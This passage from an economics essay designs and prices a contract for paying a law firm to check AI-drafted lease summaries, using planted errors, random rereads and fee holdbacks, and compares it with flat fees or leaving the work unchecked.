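Suppose that 1% of the summaries are still wrong after every useful automatic test, and that a careful reviewer catches four errors in five. The buyer hires a law firm to check them and chooses an independent back-checker, whom it pays in advance. The contract might say:

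1. The buyer runs the drafting AI and sends the drafts to the back-checker, who plants 50 errors before the firm sees anything.
2. The buyer pays the firm $50 for each wrong summary it corrects, planted or real, and nothing for an approval.
3. The back-checker decides which corrections are right. The firm loses $10 for each change to a summary that was already correct.
4. The back-checker rereads 100 summaries at random. If the firm has corrected 30 or fewer planted errors, or fewer than three real ones, the back-checker rereads the other 900.
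5. The buyer holds back $500 of the fee for a year and deducts $250 for each missed error that the back-checker or anybody else finds.
6. The firm warrants that a person compared every summary with its clause. It forfeits the whole fee if it corrects 30 or fewer planted errors, or if a full reread finds more than six real errors it missed.

| Part of the contract | Average cost | Failure it prevents |
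|---|---|---|
| Drafting, priced separately | $50 | The firm compares the file with its own drafts and finds the planted errors in seconds |
| $50 for each of about 48 corrections | $2,400 | The firm approves summaries unread |
| Planting 50 errors | $250 | The firm stops reading because real errors are rare |
| Judging about ten claimed real errors | $100 | The firm rewords good summaries to earn the bonus |
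| Rereading 100 summaries | $200 | The firm recognizes the planted errors and ignores the rest |
| Rereading the other 900, about once in 70 jobs | $25 | The firm corrects the planted errors from a leaked list |
| Holding back $500 | −$95 | The firm has spent its fee before late errors appear |
| Warranty | About $0 | The buyer suspects a careless review but can't point to a breach |
| Total | $2,930 | |

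About 1.8 errors remain on average, which cost the buyer $900. The total cost is $3,830, which is $1,220 less than the $5,050 cost of drafting the summaries and leaving them unchecked. A careful firm spends $2,000 worth of time on reading and makes a profit of about $300.

The fourth term is an adaptive contract, which calls for an expensive reread if the firm corrects fewer than three real errors. Counting these corrections takes almost no effort. A careful firm should correct about eight errors and will correct fewer than three only 1.4% of the time, so it will rarely trigger the reread.

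A firm that gets the list of planted errors can still cheat. It could correct all 50, read on until it finds three real errors, and stop after about 375 summaries. Its profit would be about $1,500, five times a careful firm's. None of the payment terms prevents this. The buyer's main protection is that the back-checker has no reason to give the list away, so the firm must not be allowed to choose or pay the back-checker, the way Gujarat's factories were allowed to choose and pay their auditors.

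Another way to beat the test is to run an AI over the summaries and correct whatever it flags. If the planted errors are artificial, the AI may find most of them and still miss the real ones, because it overlooks the same kinds of errors as the drafting AI. The back-checker should try the planted errors on a few AI reviewers beforehand and replace any they catch. The rest will be harder for people to find too, so the buyer may have to raise the $50 and lower the pass mark.

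The contract also needs a way to end. If the AI's error rate falls to 0.2%, the firm will keep reading because it still earns enough from the planted errors to cover its time, but each check will save the buyer only about 80 cents. Under these terms, the contract is worth its cost when the error rate is above about 0.7%, compared with 0.5% for a careful reviewer who needs no monitoring.

### When the contract isn't worth writing

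The table leaves out the lawyer's fee for writing the terms. Two hours at $300 an hour would cost $600, reducing the $1,220 saving to $620. With that fee, the contract loses money on jobs of fewer than about 500 summaries, unless the buyer can reuse the terms. Small jobs also provide weaker evidence. At the same rate of planted errors, a batch of 100 summaries would contain only about five, and a careful reviewer will miss two or more of them about one time in four.

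The alternative for such jobs is to pay a flat fee and trust the firm. If the buyer pays $2,300 for all 1,000 summaries, the result depends on how likely the firm is to read them.

| What the buyer does | Expected total cost, including errors |
|---|---|
| Leaves the summaries unchecked | $5,050 |
| Pays a flat fee, with a 50% chance that the firm reads them | $5,350 |
| Uses the contract, with new terms written for this job | $4,430 |
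| Uses the contract, with terms it already has | $3,830 |
| Pays a flat fee to a firm that is certain to read them | $3,350 |

A buyer who is more than 73% sure that the firm will read everything should pay the flat fee and save the cost of writing a contract. A buyer who already has the terms written should do so only if at least 88% sure. Occasional buyers therefore gain the most from trusting the firm, but they have the least basis for doing so. Regular buyers have more, since a firm that expects seven or more further jobs has good reason to read everything. They can also use the full contract on one job in five to check whether it does.

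Some work has no known right answer, so nobody can plant a clear error in it. Whether the company should make the acquisition is a matter of judgment, and so were many of the recommendations in Deloitte's report. But such reports also contain references, quotations and arithmetic, which do have right answers. The buyer can plant errors among those and pay for the judgment separately, with a flat fee to somebody whose reputation is at stake. Reputation is a fairly weak incentive here, because bad advice can take years to show and the adviser can usually blame circumstances.

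The contract also depends on someone being able to judge cheaply whether a flagged error is real. If a specialist needs an hour at $300 for each of the ten claims, judging them costs $3,000, more than the contract saves. The buyer can ask the firm to quote the words in the lease that prove the summary wrong, which a nonspecialist can often compare with the summary. If that doesn't work, the buyer can pay only for planted errors, where the back-checker already knows the answer, though the firm may then ignore real mistakes that don't look planted.

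Leaving the work unchecked is often reasonable, particularly when the buyer can fix an error after noticing it. For a job of 100 summaries with an error rate of 1%, unchecked work costs the buyer $500 on average. Paying a perfectly trustworthy reader a flat fee of $230 would bring the total to $330, so checking saves at most $170, or about the price of half an hour of a lawyer's time. The buyer can itself read the few summaries where an error would cost far more than $500, such as any that concern the headquarters or the largest customers.
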